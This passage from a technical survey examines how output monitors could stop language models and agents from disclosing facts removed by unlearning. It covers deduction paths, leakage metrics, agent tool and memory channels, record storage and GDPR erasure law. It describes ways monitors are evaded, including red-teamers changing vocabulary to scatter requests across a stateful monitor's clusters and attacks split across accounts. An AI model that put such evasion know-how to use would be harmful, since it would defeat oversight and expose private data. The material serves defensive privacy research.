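For each forgotten fact, the monitor could test every combination of up to three claims, which means 1,350 combinations for 20 claims and about 1.33 million for 200. Applying rules usually takes less computation. From facts 1 and 2, the monitor derives that Hsiao's father passed the examination, and fact 3 then gives his profession. The monitor adds each derived claim to the collection, continues until no new claims appear, and then looks for F. Someone must write the rules and turn ordinary prose into claims that fit them. A language model can assess the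 whole collection without rules, but it may miss a step.

### Deep unlearning

Researchers have mostly studied this problem as a weakness of unlearning, not as a task for a monitor. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) call a fact deeply unlearned if it does not follow from the facts the model still holds. Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts that unlearning removed, and R a set of logical rules. The deductive closure Ω(K \ U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. A fact F is deeply unlearned if it is not in this closure.

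A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal achieves this, with no fact in it that the method could have spared. In the Hsiao example there are three such sets, each containing F and one of the supporting facts. Wu and colleagues define a method's recall as

recall = max |U ∩ U*| / |U*|,

where the maximum is over all minimal sets U*. A method that removes only F has a recall of 1/2. Accuracy is the share of facts outside the best-matching minimal set that the model retains. Any recall below 1 means that someone can still deduce the fact, because a method that had blocked every deduction would have removed at least one minimal set completely.

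The researchers tested this on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, with 48 rules. In one example, the model must forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but it retains the information that her husband and Wyatt's father are the same man. They unlearned 55 family facts, one at a time, using four methods on four models. No method averaged at least 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest, with an accuracy of 0.77 when recall was at least 0.8. Deeply unlearning one fact could require removing more than ten.

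The models are old, and most real knowledge doesn't follow such tidy rules. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness*, used real facts from YAGO3-10, a database built from Wikipedia and other sources, and allowed for uncertain inferences. They asked the unlearned model about related facts and kept those it affirmed with reasonable confidence. A second language model, o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts supported the forgotten one. Effectiveness was the relative fall in this rating after unlearning. In most of their tests, it was at least 20% lower when the rating took related facts into account than when it covered only the forgotten fact.

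For example, one model had to forget that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Wei and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for "yes", "no" and "unknown", and did not count a fact as known if the entropy was above 1. Unlearning raised the entropy for this fact from 0.252 to 1.127, so it counted as forgotten when tested directly. But the model still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.512) and that this company owned Brookfield Place (entropy 0.441). The judge inferred the forgotten fact from these two. The inference is plausible but does not strictly follow, since a company can own buildings that its best-known architects did not design, so a monitor limited to strict entailment would miss it.

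The same kind of judge could serve as a monitor if it were given the claims in a user's conversation instead of the model's answers to test questions. Wei and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of three PhD students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. In some cases the judge missed a chain of several steps. When it gave much higher ratings than the students, there were often 50 to 100 related facts, and the students had probably missed some connections. A long conversation could contain that many claims, so human review may not be a dependable check on such a monitor.

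### Breaking the paths to a forgotten fact

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to remove enough supporting knowledge to prevent a model from deducing the forgotten fact. For example, a model can deduce that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from the fact that they have the same parents. The method searches the model's knowledge for paths of facts that support the target. It then finds a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that includes at least one fact from every path. The method therefore tends to remove facts in which the model has low confidence.

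The table gives their results for NPO on Harry Potter facts. The path score is 1 if unlearning has broken every supporting path and 0 if it has had no effect. The last column gives the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answered as before.

| Model | Facts removed | Path score | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target only | 0.794 | 0.889 |
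| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and all supporting facts | 0.965 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.777 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target only | 0.568 | 0.897 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma4-31B | Target and minimum cut | 0.700 | 0.900 |

Removing everything ruined the Gemma model, which also scored zero on a reasoning test. The minimum cut avoided this but left many more paths usable. Even Qwen's score of 0.926 doesn't rule out recovery, because it is an average over paths. A target with 27 paths would get that score if two survived intact, and a reader needs only one of them to reassemble the fact.

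A monitor has an advantage here because it doesn't have to remove the supporting facts for everyone. The developer could search for the paths when a deletion request arrives and store them in the reference record. The monitor would record which facts on each path a reader had received and block any fact that would complete a path. Wang and colleagues' search took an average of 80.2 seconds per target, which is too slow to run during a conversation but fast enough to run in advance.

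The stored paths would be incomplete, however. The search found at least one valid path for 93% of the targets with Gemma and 96% with Qwen. For Gemma, it found 1,376 paths, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph the researchers built from the books. The 100 targets were the ones with the most supporting paths, about 28 each in that graph, so an ordinary personal fact may be easier to protect.

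### Reaching the fact by elimination

A supporting path is only one way to reach a forgotten fact. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions with six logical forms, including chains of facts, aliases and elimination. They measured how much unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on each form, as a percentage of its original accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B and an unlearning method called task vectors, accuracy fell by 63.5% on chains, but by only 34.9% on elimination and 27.6% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. A test that used only direct questions and chains could therefore be misleading. Another method, attention shifting, made the same model more accurate on three of the six forms, including chains.

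This differs from deep unlearning because many of these questions ask about a consequence of the forgotten fact. If the model must forget that a man was a French citizen, the question may ask which continent his country was in. "Europe" doesn't reveal the country, but it narrows the possibilities, and several such answers can narrow them to one. If a reader knows that Hsiao's father was a doctor, teacher, architect or civil engineer, truthfully denying the first three reveals his profession without any answer mentioning engineering. A monitor would need to track which possibilities remain, as well as the statements it has let through.

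### Measuring what an observer learns

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, offer a way to do this with probabilities. They imagine an observer who wants the answer to a forbidden question q and updates their beliefs after each reply. The prior p(a|q) is the probability the observer gives to answer a before talking to the model. The posterior p(a|h,q) is the probability after a set of exchanges h. If a* is the correct answer, the impermissible information leakage is

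L = p(a*|h,q) · ln[p(a*|h,q) / p(a*|q)].

The logarithm measures how much the belief has grown. Multiplying by the posterior gives more weight to an observer who ends up confident. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the leakage is 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

Suppose an observer starts with a 0.05 probability that Hsiao's father is a civil engineer, which is odds of 1 to 19. If fact 1 is 19 times as likely if he is one as if he isn't, the odds become 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. If fact 2 multiplies the odds by nine, the probability rises to 0.9, and fact 3 makes it certain. The last column shows the leakage if the monitor uses the observer's belief just before each answer as a new prior.

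| Facts received | Belief | Total leakage | Leakage from latest answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 0.53 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.11 |

The answer that completes the deduction leaks the least on its own. A monitor that started over with each answer and blocked anything above 0.5 would let it through, while one that kept the original prior would find a total leakage of 3.00.

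A model's replies can vary, so Glukhov and colleagues also define the expected leakage,

I = Σ_h P(h) Σ_{a in A} p(a|h,q) · ln[p(a|h,q) / p(a|q)].

P(h) is the probability of a particular set of exchanges, and A contains every answer the observer should not learn. A system satisfies (k, ε)-information censorship if I is at most ε for any observer the developer has accounted for and any k questions. Checking every combination of k questions is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues derive a bound from single exchanges. If one exchange leaks at most ε on average, then k exchanges leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between replies. They argue that this term is zero if the replies are deterministic or independent given the observer's prior.

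### What the guarantee costs

They then describe a mechanism that satisfies the single-exchange limit. It returns the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise a safe one, such as an empty string. If the worst question would leak I_max without protection, then

t = min(ε / I_max, 1).

Asking outright for the profession could raise the belief of the observer above from 0.05 to 1, so I_max is 3.00. Suppose the developer wants the expected leakage over ten exchanges to stay below 0.3 and the dependence term is zero. Each exchange may then leak 0.03, so t is 0.01 and users would receive a real reply to one request in a hundred. Glukhov and colleagues show that the expected usefulness of the replies falls in the same proportion if the safe replies are useless.

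A developer could apply the mechanism only to questions related to the forget set, but would first have to recognise them, and questions about an examination do not look related to Hsiao. The guarantee also holds only on average. If the one real reply in a hundred states the father's profession, whoever receives it learns the whole fact. This seems a poor trade-off for protecting a personal fact that fits in a single sentence.

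The leakage measure may be more useful than the mechanism. A monitor could ask a separate observer model the forbidden question, with and without the user's conversation in its prompt, and compare the probabilities it gives to the forgotten answer. Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage in a similar way on WMDP questions. The observer's average gain was 0.38 to 0.95 from series of related questions, typically about six exchanges long. A safety filter that checked inputs and outputs one at a time averaged at most 0.34 flags per series.

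For unlearning, the observer model must not have already learned the forgotten fact. If it has, its prior is close to 1 and the leakage is close to zero whatever the conversation contains. A model trained without the forget set would work for Hsiao, but it would be much harder to find one whose training data never mentioned a well-known person. Even a good observer model that relies on the meaning of the replies could miss purely statistical traces. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, found that someone with a model's weights can sometimes infer a secret in its prompt from outputs that neither state nor imply it.

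### Monitors that remember earlier requests

The best evidence on linking separate requests comes from work on misuse, such as cyberattacks, rather than unlearning. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for harmful projects that people split across several accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then embeds the request with its context and clusters it with similar requests from any account, keeping the most suspicious examples in each cluster. If the new request scores high, or its cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the saved examples together and decides whether to refuse.

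Brown and colleagues hid simulated attacks among ordinary conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks, with false positives in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one context at a time caught 75.0%, with false positives in 2.72%.

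With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the harmful conversations and the ordinary one caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. At that rate, either monitor would interrupt about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. Real traffic probably contains an even smaller share of attacks, and the new monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

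Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter related requests across neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous examples could stay in a cluster and cause false positives. The researchers responded by searching several related clusters at once and removing duplicates. As related activity built up in other sessions, the monitor became more likely to flag a request, but a longer history within one conversation made little difference after the first few thousand tokens.

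Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared monitors on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. In one part of the benchmark, several requests that each look innocent add up to a harmful goal. The researchers also marked a harm window, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the moment it carries out the goal. The table shows results for Gemma 4 26B as the monitor, with false positives on at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

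| What the monitor judged | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside harm window |
|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Full history, combined purpose of the requests | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Full history, agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant quotations from the history | 93.2% | 49.5% |

History clearly helped with detection, but all the monitors had poor timing, and most of the mistimed flags came too early. The percentages in the last column are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. For most of the models the researchers tried as monitors, even the versions that judged the agent's actions also wrongly flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

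Both errors would matter for forgotten facts. A monitor that acted too early would block the examination rules for someone who knew nothing about Hsiao's father, and one that acted too late would leave the reader with all three facts. The monitor should also ignore a reply that declines to name his profession. The version that first extracts relevant quotations and then judges them together looks the easiest to adapt, since the quotations could be the facts on a stored path. Brown and colleagues call a compute-intensive judge only in rare cases, which should also work here and would limit the resources needed to keep such records.

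The suspicion scores would not work here, because a question about a city examination is not suspicious and would add nothing to a cluster's total. Similarity would also be a weak guide, because facts 1 and 3 have little in common until fact 2 connects them. A monitor for forgotten facts would have to group answers by the people, offices and examinations they mention, and score each answer by whether it supplied a missing piece of a path.

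Linking accounts is also riskier when the pieces are legitimate answers. Over a few months, unrelated users might between them receive all three facts, even though none of them learns what Hsiao's father does. A monitor that pooled everyone's answers would then refuse the next question about the examination, because answering it would appear to complete the disclosure. To avoid such refusals, the monitor would need evidence of which accounts belong to the same person or to people working together, and the text of the answers is unlikely to provide it.

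## Reasoning traces, tool calls and other text that an agent produces

The monitors described so far mostly check the text that a user receives. An AI agent, which is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as a search engine, handles much more text. If someone asks what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does, the agent may write a plan, send her name to a database, receive a record containing "civil engineer" and then reply that it cannot help. A monitor that checks only the final answer would detect nothing. Whether it matters that the fact appears in the agent's working text depends on who can read that text and where it goes next.

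### How K-Bench tests an agent

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, present a benchmark for unlearning in agents. They invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and put 1,000 of them in the forget set. Their agent writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result, for up to six rounds. The researchers look for the requested fact in six channels:

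1. the agent's written reasoning
2. the arguments it sends to a tool, such as a name to look up
3. the results that the tool returns, together with those arguments
4. the passages that a document search returns
5. the final answer
6. a summary that the researchers request afterwards

A query counts as leaked if the fact appears in any of these channels. In each test, the agent can find the fact in only one place, which may be the model's weights, the prompt, a collection of text passages or a database. The researchers therefore know where a leaked fact came from.

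One of the invented people is Jordan Avery, a civil engineer born on 14 July 1983. Suppose someone asks for Avery's date of birth. If the date is in the weights, the agent recalls it while reasoning and repeats it in the summary. If it is in the prompt, the agent copies it into the answer. If it is in the database, it appears in the tool result when the agent looks up Avery's record. A check of the final answer would catch only the leak from the prompt.

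Databases were easier to monitor across the whole test than in this example, because the agent usually repeated what it found in the database. The table gives the percentage of queries that leaked with Llama-3.1-8B before any unlearning.

| Location of the fact | Leaked in the answer | Leaked in any channel | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15.2 | 68.2 | Requested summary |
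| Prompt | 19.2 | 22.3 | Tool arguments |
| Text passages | 20.3 | 60.2 | Tool results |
| Database | 83.2 | 85.5 | Tool results |

The large difference for the weights needs careful interpretation, because the summary comes from a fresh prompt outside the agent's run and so is closer to a second question than to text an ordinary user would see. Llama also failed to complete 45% of its runs in this setting, which lowered the figure for answers. However, Mistral-7B completed all its runs, and its rate still rose from 19.0% to 41.5% when the researchers added the summary.

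No test registered a leak in the document-search channel, even when the passages contained the facts. This is probably because the scoring program recorded those passages as tool results.

The last three rows of the table show that the agent leaked facts in 22% to 86% of queries, while TOFU and MUSE, applied to the same model, detected almost no sign of them. Both benchmark results were correct for the model, which had never learned these facts and read them only when it ran. A test of the weights therefore cannot establish whether a company's whole service has stopped disclosing something. As with the retrieved biography of Hsiao, these leaks are not a failure of unlearning by the usual standard.

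### Cleaning only the answer

Yu and colleagues also tested StaR, a method that filters protected facts out of a model's reasoning, but replaced its trained detector with a simpler similarity check. When the database contained the facts, StaR reduced the leak rate in answers from 83.2% to 46.3%. The tool results still contained the facts for 85.7% of queries, so the any-channel rate did not fall. In one run, StaR altered Robert Gill's date of birth in the answer, but the correct date, 17 March 1999, remained in the tool result.

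The researchers describe this as the secret migrating to another channel, which is misleading because the tool results already contained the facts for 85.5% of queries before StaR was applied. StaR cleaned one channel but left the facts in the tool results.

A further test used more realistic records from another benchmark, LUME. StaR reduced leaks of birth dates in Llama's answers from 99.4% to 1.4%, but the rate in the tool results stayed at 99.4%. A user who sees only the answers therefore encounters far fewer leaks, while someone who can open the agent's log can find as many as before. The any-channel rule gives the same score whether or not the reader has access to the log.

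### Agents that only seem to have forgotten

An agent can also stop leaking removed content because it can no longer do its task. Yu and colleagues saw this after editing the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. The agent planned the right lookup but sent the tool a placeholder from its instructions instead of the person's name. The database returned nothing, and the agent repeated itself until it ran out of rounds. No birth date appeared in any channel, but the agent also could no longer look up people whose information was meant to be retained.

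To account for this, the researchers give each method a score of

K = (1 − L)(1 − |R|)(1 − B),

where L is the leakage for forgotten people, R is the change in how often the agent gives facts about retained people, and B is the increase in the share of failed runs. For partial disclosures, L counts the share of the fact's words that appear in the most revealing channel. One of the edits reduced L to 0 when the facts were in Llama's weights. But R was −0.797, and failed runs rose from 46% to 100%, so B was 0.54. The score was therefore 1 × 0.203 × 0.46, or 0.093. The untreated agent, which leaked freely, scored 0.231.

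The researchers also tested 20 published weight-based unlearning methods on three models with the facts in their weights, and no method demonstrably removed them. In 32 of the 60 combinations, the agent collapsed, meaning at least half of its runs on either forgotten or retained people failed. Two of those cases were only slightly worse than the untreated Llama agent, which already failed in about half of its runs on one of the sets.

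The best method was different for each model. The best on Llama was FLAT, which trains the model to refuse and scored 0.763. FLAT kept the complete facts out of all six channels, even when the researchers reworded the questions. The researchers still do not count this as removal, because a model that refuses may still hold the facts. The score cannot show whether FLAT removed the facts either, since Llama's retain model scored lower, at 0.669, partly because its agent often failed.

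ECO, which scrambles the forgotten person's name in the prompt, did better than all twenty methods on the other two models. But the researchers told it which questions concerned forgotten people, so it could not make the mistakes a real classifier would make. With the name scrambled, the agent often found someone else's record when the facts were in the passages or the database, and gave that person's real address, occupation or employer. The benchmark did not count these disclosures. Some of these people were also in the forget set, and counting their details would roughly double ECO's leakage on these tests, to between 0.11 and 0.16.

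These results imply that a monitor should compare an answer with the records of everyone in the forget set, because the scrambled name can lead the agent to the wrong person. They also imply that fewer alarms are a good sign only if the agent still answers questions about retained people.

The benchmark probably underestimates what a determined person could extract. Its questions are fixed, and none of them follows up on what an earlier channel revealed. It counts a fact as recovered only if the whole fact appears in one channel, so it would miss an address split across the reasoning, the tool arguments and the answer. It also doesn't test the case where a fact is in both the weights and a database, which must be common in practice.

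### Copies in an agent's memory

Many agents save notes from earlier conversations. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user deletes one of these notes. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a memory containing a private code, built a summary of the memory and then deleted the original message. A single question recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 cases that used unfamiliar wording and types of code. Matched agents that had never received the codes produced none of them.

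The summary was the stored messages joined together, so the codes survived, as expected. A summary written by a model might leave them out, but the experiment still shows why deleting the original record is not enough. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers also removed all summaries based on that record and rebuilt them from the remaining messages. This required a complete account of which summaries used which messages. An output monitor would be most useful where that account has gaps.

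Searching the memory for the deleted code is a weaker safeguard than monitoring the answer. In another test, the memory contained the three parts of each code separately, along with a rule for joining them. Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3 models gave the complete code in 61.5% to 99.0% of cases. A monitor on the answer could have matched the code exactly, but a search of the memory for the full code would have found nothing.

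Saleh and colleagues also filtered what the agent wrote to memory. The filter stopped the agent from saving a deleted code again, but it could not remove the copy in the summary or undo an earlier disclosure. Blocking new copies helped somewhat with Qwen. In one set of 76 cases where the agent had recovered the code, it gave the code again in a new session 64 times if it had not saved the code and all 76 times if it had. The effect was smaller or absent for the other two models.

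In the same work, Mistral and Phi-3 initially scored zero for recovery, although their replies contained the code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, respectively. The prompt had asked for the code in a nested field, but the scoring program checked a different one. A monitor that checks only the expected part of a structured reply would miss the same disclosures.

The evidence that memory reverses unlearning of the weights is less clear. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) extended TOFU with a memory and a collection of web pages, and tested three unlearning methods on two models. Adding memory increased the word overlap with forgotten answers for five of the six unlearned models, in one case from 16.8% to 30.1%. They conclude that memory can restore what unlearning removed. But according to the caption of their system diagram, neither the memory nor the web pages contained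 the forgotten authors. If so, the memory cannot have supplied the missing facts, and the answers may only have become more similar in style to TOFU's. Other parts of the paper describe pages covering all 200 authors, so it is hard to know what the agent could retrieve.

### Facts that return through a search

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about tools in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*. They used NPO to make Qwen-3-4B forget facts about famous people and about the Harry Potter books, then let the unlearned model use tools such as web search. The table shows the overlap between its final answers and the forgotten answers. The last row shows the result after a second stage of training, which penalises the agent for trying to find a forgotten fact, and more heavily if its final answer reveals the fact.

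| Model | Famous people | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without tools | 57.7 | 37.9 |
| Unlearned, without tools | 44.6 | 9.7 |
| Unlearned, with tools | 68.6 | 29.8 |
| Unlearned and trained again, with tools | 47.5 | 15.8 |

The unlearned agents also tended to use tools more often for questions about forgotten subjects. The second stage of training reduced this tendency, but the scores stayed above those of the unlearned model without tools. Chen and colleagues scored only the final answer, so their results do not show how often the forgotten facts still appeared in what the tools returned.

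The researchers train the model because they assume that another company will build the agent after the model's release, so the original developer cannot monitor the agent or choose its tools. The company running the agent can do both, and the researchers suggest that a monitor could detect attempts to find a forgotten fact before the agent writes its answer. They treat repeating a public source as a failure only when the developer has to keep the fact out of every answer.

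Tools can also make an agent worse at answering questions about both forgotten and retained material. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, web search reduced the average score for forgotten authors from 29.7% to 12.9% and the score for retained authors from 34.9% to 17.3%. The unlearned Qwen3-8B models returned an empty answer to between 24% and 58% of the questions. The lower score for forgotten authors is therefore poor evidence of better forgetting.

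### Messages between models

Some systems give a question to several models and have another model combine their replies. *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026) tests teams in which three copies of an unlearned model write proposals and a fourth copy writes the final answer. With Llama-3.1-8B and seven unlearning methods, overlap with the forgotten TOFU answers was 8.5 to 18.5 percentage points higher for the team's answers than for the same model's direct answers. For SimNPO, the overlap was 28.6% for the team and 16.2% for the model alone. Collaboration therefore exposed more of the forgotten content even to users who could not see the messages between the models.

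The messages can reveal a fact that the final answer omits. In one example, the model refused a direct request for an email address, but the team's messages gave clues to its format, owner and domain. To measure this, the researchers gave the messages and the final answer to a separate model and asked it to reconstruct the forgotten answer. When they trained the team's model to withhold facts only from direct and final answers, the reconstruction overlapped with the forgotten answer by 41.8%. Training the team's model to limit what the separate model could reconstruct reduced the overlap to 19.3%, and performance on retained authors was similar.

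A monitor could check each message before the model that writes the final answer receives it. Because the clues may be in different messages, the monitor would also have to read the messages together. A monitor that checks only the final answer can protect the user from a disclosure but cannot stop the other models from receiving the fact.

### Which channels to monitor

The any-channel rule makes sense for an auditor with access to the full log. Most users see much less, and a company has to decide which text it is responsible for. The final answer always needs a check, and so does the reasoning if the product displays it. Displaying the reasoning can disclose considerably more than the answer alone. Six of the eight commercially hosted models that Yu and colleagues tested return reasoning text to the developer who calls them. When the prompt contained the facts, this text included the requested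 fact for 75% to 100% of queries. Nemotron 3 Nano's reasoning included it for 88.5% of queries, and its answer for 53.5%. A developer who showed users the reasoning but filtered only the answer would still expose most of these facts.

Tool arguments can leave the company without the user seeing them. If the agent searches the web for "Hsiao Yun-Hwa father civil engineer", the search company receives the fact even if the final answer is a refusal. When the facts were in text passages, the eight hosted models leaked them in tool arguments on between zero and 20.5% of queries. The benchmark's tools did not send anything to an outside company, but many real tools do. A monitor therefore has to check the arguments before the agent calls the tool.

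A forgotten fact in a tool result shows that a database or document collection still holds the fact and that the agent can access it. If the deletion request covers that source, the company should delete the record, and the monitor's alarm is useful mainly because it identifies the record. If the source belongs to someone else, the monitor can remove the fact before the agent reads it. The fact is also easier to recognise at this stage, because a database returns a date or an occupation in a predictable form, whereas the agent may later reword it.

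Removing facts from tool results can stop legitimate work. A payroll agent may need an employee's date of birth to calculate a pension, even though it must not tell other staff. The monitor should let the tool result through and check the places where the date could reach someone not authorised to see it, including the answer, any displayed reasoning and calls to outside tools. It should also check what the agent saves to memory if other people's sessions use the same memory, and logs if support staff or contractors can read them. Each check adds computation, so a company has reason to leave out channels that only authorised people and systems can read.

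## What the monitor stores and what its behaviour discloses

A company that has deleted a fact from its databases, logs and saved memories may still hold it in the monitor's reference record. To recognise "Her father is a civil engineer", the monitor needs that sentence or something derived from it. Anyone who steals the record may learn what the company promised to remove, and an ordinary user may learn some of it by noticing which answers the monitor blocks.

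### Five forms of record

The table compares the main forms a record can take.

| Record | What it can recognise | What a thief could learn | Adding an entry | Withdrawing an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Copies, paraphrases and, with a capable judge, deductions | Everything | Immediate | Immediate |
| Names only | Mentions of the name | Who is on the list | Immediate | Immediate |
| Hashes | Exact copies | Any entry the thief can guess | Immediate | Immediate for a simple list, but a Bloom filter needs rebuilding |
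| Embeddings | Text of similar meaning, with errors | Often the original wording | Immediate | Immediate |
| Classifier weights | Text that resembles the training examples | Possibly whether a given text was an example | Usually retraining | Usually retraining |

The full text of the removed material is the most useful record for a monitor to store, but also the most dangerous. A list of names is much less sensitive, but a monitor that uses one can catch indirect references only if its checking model still knows the facts, as with ALU. The company then keeps the removed material in that model's weights instead.

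Some entries are mistakes, like ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer", and need to be withdrawn. A Bloom filter can't drop a single entry, since other entries may share its bits. The company has to build a new filter from the remaining entries, which it can do only if it kept them in some other form. A company that stores embeddings also needs the original text when it switches to a better embedding model, because the old vectors don't match the new ones and have to be recomputed.

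### Why hashing a birth date protects little

A hash function is hard to reverse, but anyone can hash a guess and compare the result. A century has about 36,500 dates, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in under a second. If the record contains a hash of "Jordan Avery, 14 July 1983", a thief who knows the name can easily find the date. Occupations can be found the same way, because there are few enough to try them all. Hashing protects a long passage from a private letter much better, since nobody could guess the wording.

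The usual remedies do not suit a monitor well. Adding a random value (a salt) to each entry before hashing prevents a thief from using a table computed in advance, but still leaves only 36,500 guesses per person. A deliberately slow hash function helps a little more. If each hash took a tenth of a second, trying every date would take about an hour. But the monitor would need 50 seconds to look up the 500 or so phrases in a 500-token response, and if each entry had its own salt, it would have to repeat that work for every entry.

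A secret key works better. The company mixes the key into every hash and stores it separately from the list, so a thief who has only the list cannot test guesses. A secret key cannot protect a list that other people apply themselves, like the one Apertus's developer promises, because they would all need the key.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Embeddings can preserve enough information to reconstruct the original text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to guess the text behind an embedding, embed the guess and correct it using the difference between the two embeddings. After several rounds, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It also recovered people's full names from embeddings of clinical notes. A fact such as the profession of Hsiao's father takes far fewer than 32 tokens to state, so a company should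 treat a stored embedding of that fact almost as carefully as the text itself.

*ICCU*'s centroids are probably harder to reverse, because each is the average of several questions. A group with only one question isn't protected this way, since its centroid is that question's embedding. The written rules that accompany the centroids may also reveal information if they describe one person's affairs instead of a broad topic.

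### Suppression lists

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, for example when an organisation no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent its use depended on. Exceptions include data that the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The article doesn't mention output monitors.

Direct marketing has long had a similar conflict. A company that deletes everything about a person who objects to its advertising may later buy the same address from a data supplier and write to them again. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises in *Right to object* that it is usually preferable to suppress the person's details, which means keeping "just enough information" to respect the objection. Its law-enforcement guidance, *The right to erasure and the right to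 restriction*, uses the same phrase for data that an organisation may store but not otherwise use.

Even a suppression list can hold a lot of personal data. GBG's *Suppression FAQs* describe a list that matches people by name and postcode and also records any phone numbers, email address or date of birth the company knows. A list of names alone would be less intrusive but would match other people with the same name, as ChatGPT's filter did. Some organisations keep another record to prove what they deleted. Under Newcastle-under-Lyme Borough Council's *Right to erasure policy and procedure*, this record is normally a list of the data covered by each request.

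The analogy gives clearer support to a monitor that stores names than to one that stores facts. A marketing list only has to identify the person, whereas a monitor that allows general discussion of Hsiao but blocks her father's profession has to keep the profession in some form. The company could argue that storing the profession is the minimum needed to honour her request. That argument would be harder to make for storing her whole biography, especially if blocking her name would be enough.

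France's data protection authority, CNIL, allows people to supply extra information to help a developer find their data, but the developer may use it only to help them exercise their rights (*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, 2026). Keeping that information in a monitor's record to enforce an erasure request seems to fit this purpose, but using it to train an unrelated model would not.

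A monitor could instead apply a general rule, which doesn't require an entry for each person. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that CNIL prefers general rules against generating personal data to a simple blacklist. For example, a monitor could block the birth date of every private individual. The company would not have to store Jordan Avery's date, but the monitor would also block dates that nobody had asked the company to remove.

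### Whether a filter satisfies an erasure request

Data protection authorities disagree about whether filtering counts as erasure, mainly because they disagree about whether a language model contains personal data. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), the DSK, the conference of Germany's federal and state authorities, does not generally regard filtering as erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR, because the data behind a suppressed answer may remain in the model in a form that someone could link to a person. It accepts that filters can help protect that person's rights.

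Two months later, the Hamburg authority, which belongs to the same conference, published the opposite view. According to its theses, quoted in *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024), language models store no personal data, so erasure requests can concern a system's input and output but not the model itself. On this reading, a reliable output filter could be a complete response for the running system, though the training data would still need separate treatment.

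The same disagreement appeared in the UK, where developers and industry groups responding to a consultation argued that retraining was impractical and that companies should handle erasure with output filters. Civil society groups doubted that filters could withstand jailbreaks and wanted developers to retrain models that did not comply with the law. The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* concludes that filters "may not be sufficient", because they leave the data in the model. However, the ICO points out that the right to erasure is not absolute, and that a company's legitimate interests can sometimes outweigh it.

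Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's rights do not override. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, lists output filters among the measures that can tip this balance in the company's favour (EDPB, 2024). It warns against confusing such measures with what the GDPR requires anyway, though it accepts that some of them may be legally required in a particular case. A filter may therefore help to justify running a model without settling what the company must do when someone requests erasure.

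CNIL's position is more flexible. It considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, so people's rights apply to them, but it also takes account of the cost and difficulty of compliance. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026) explains that the information is embedded in the model as statistical patterns, which makes it hard to find, change or remove. CNIL describes filters as imperfect and retraining as expensive, and PPC Land reports that CNIL requires robust filters or similar measures when retraining would be disproportionate.

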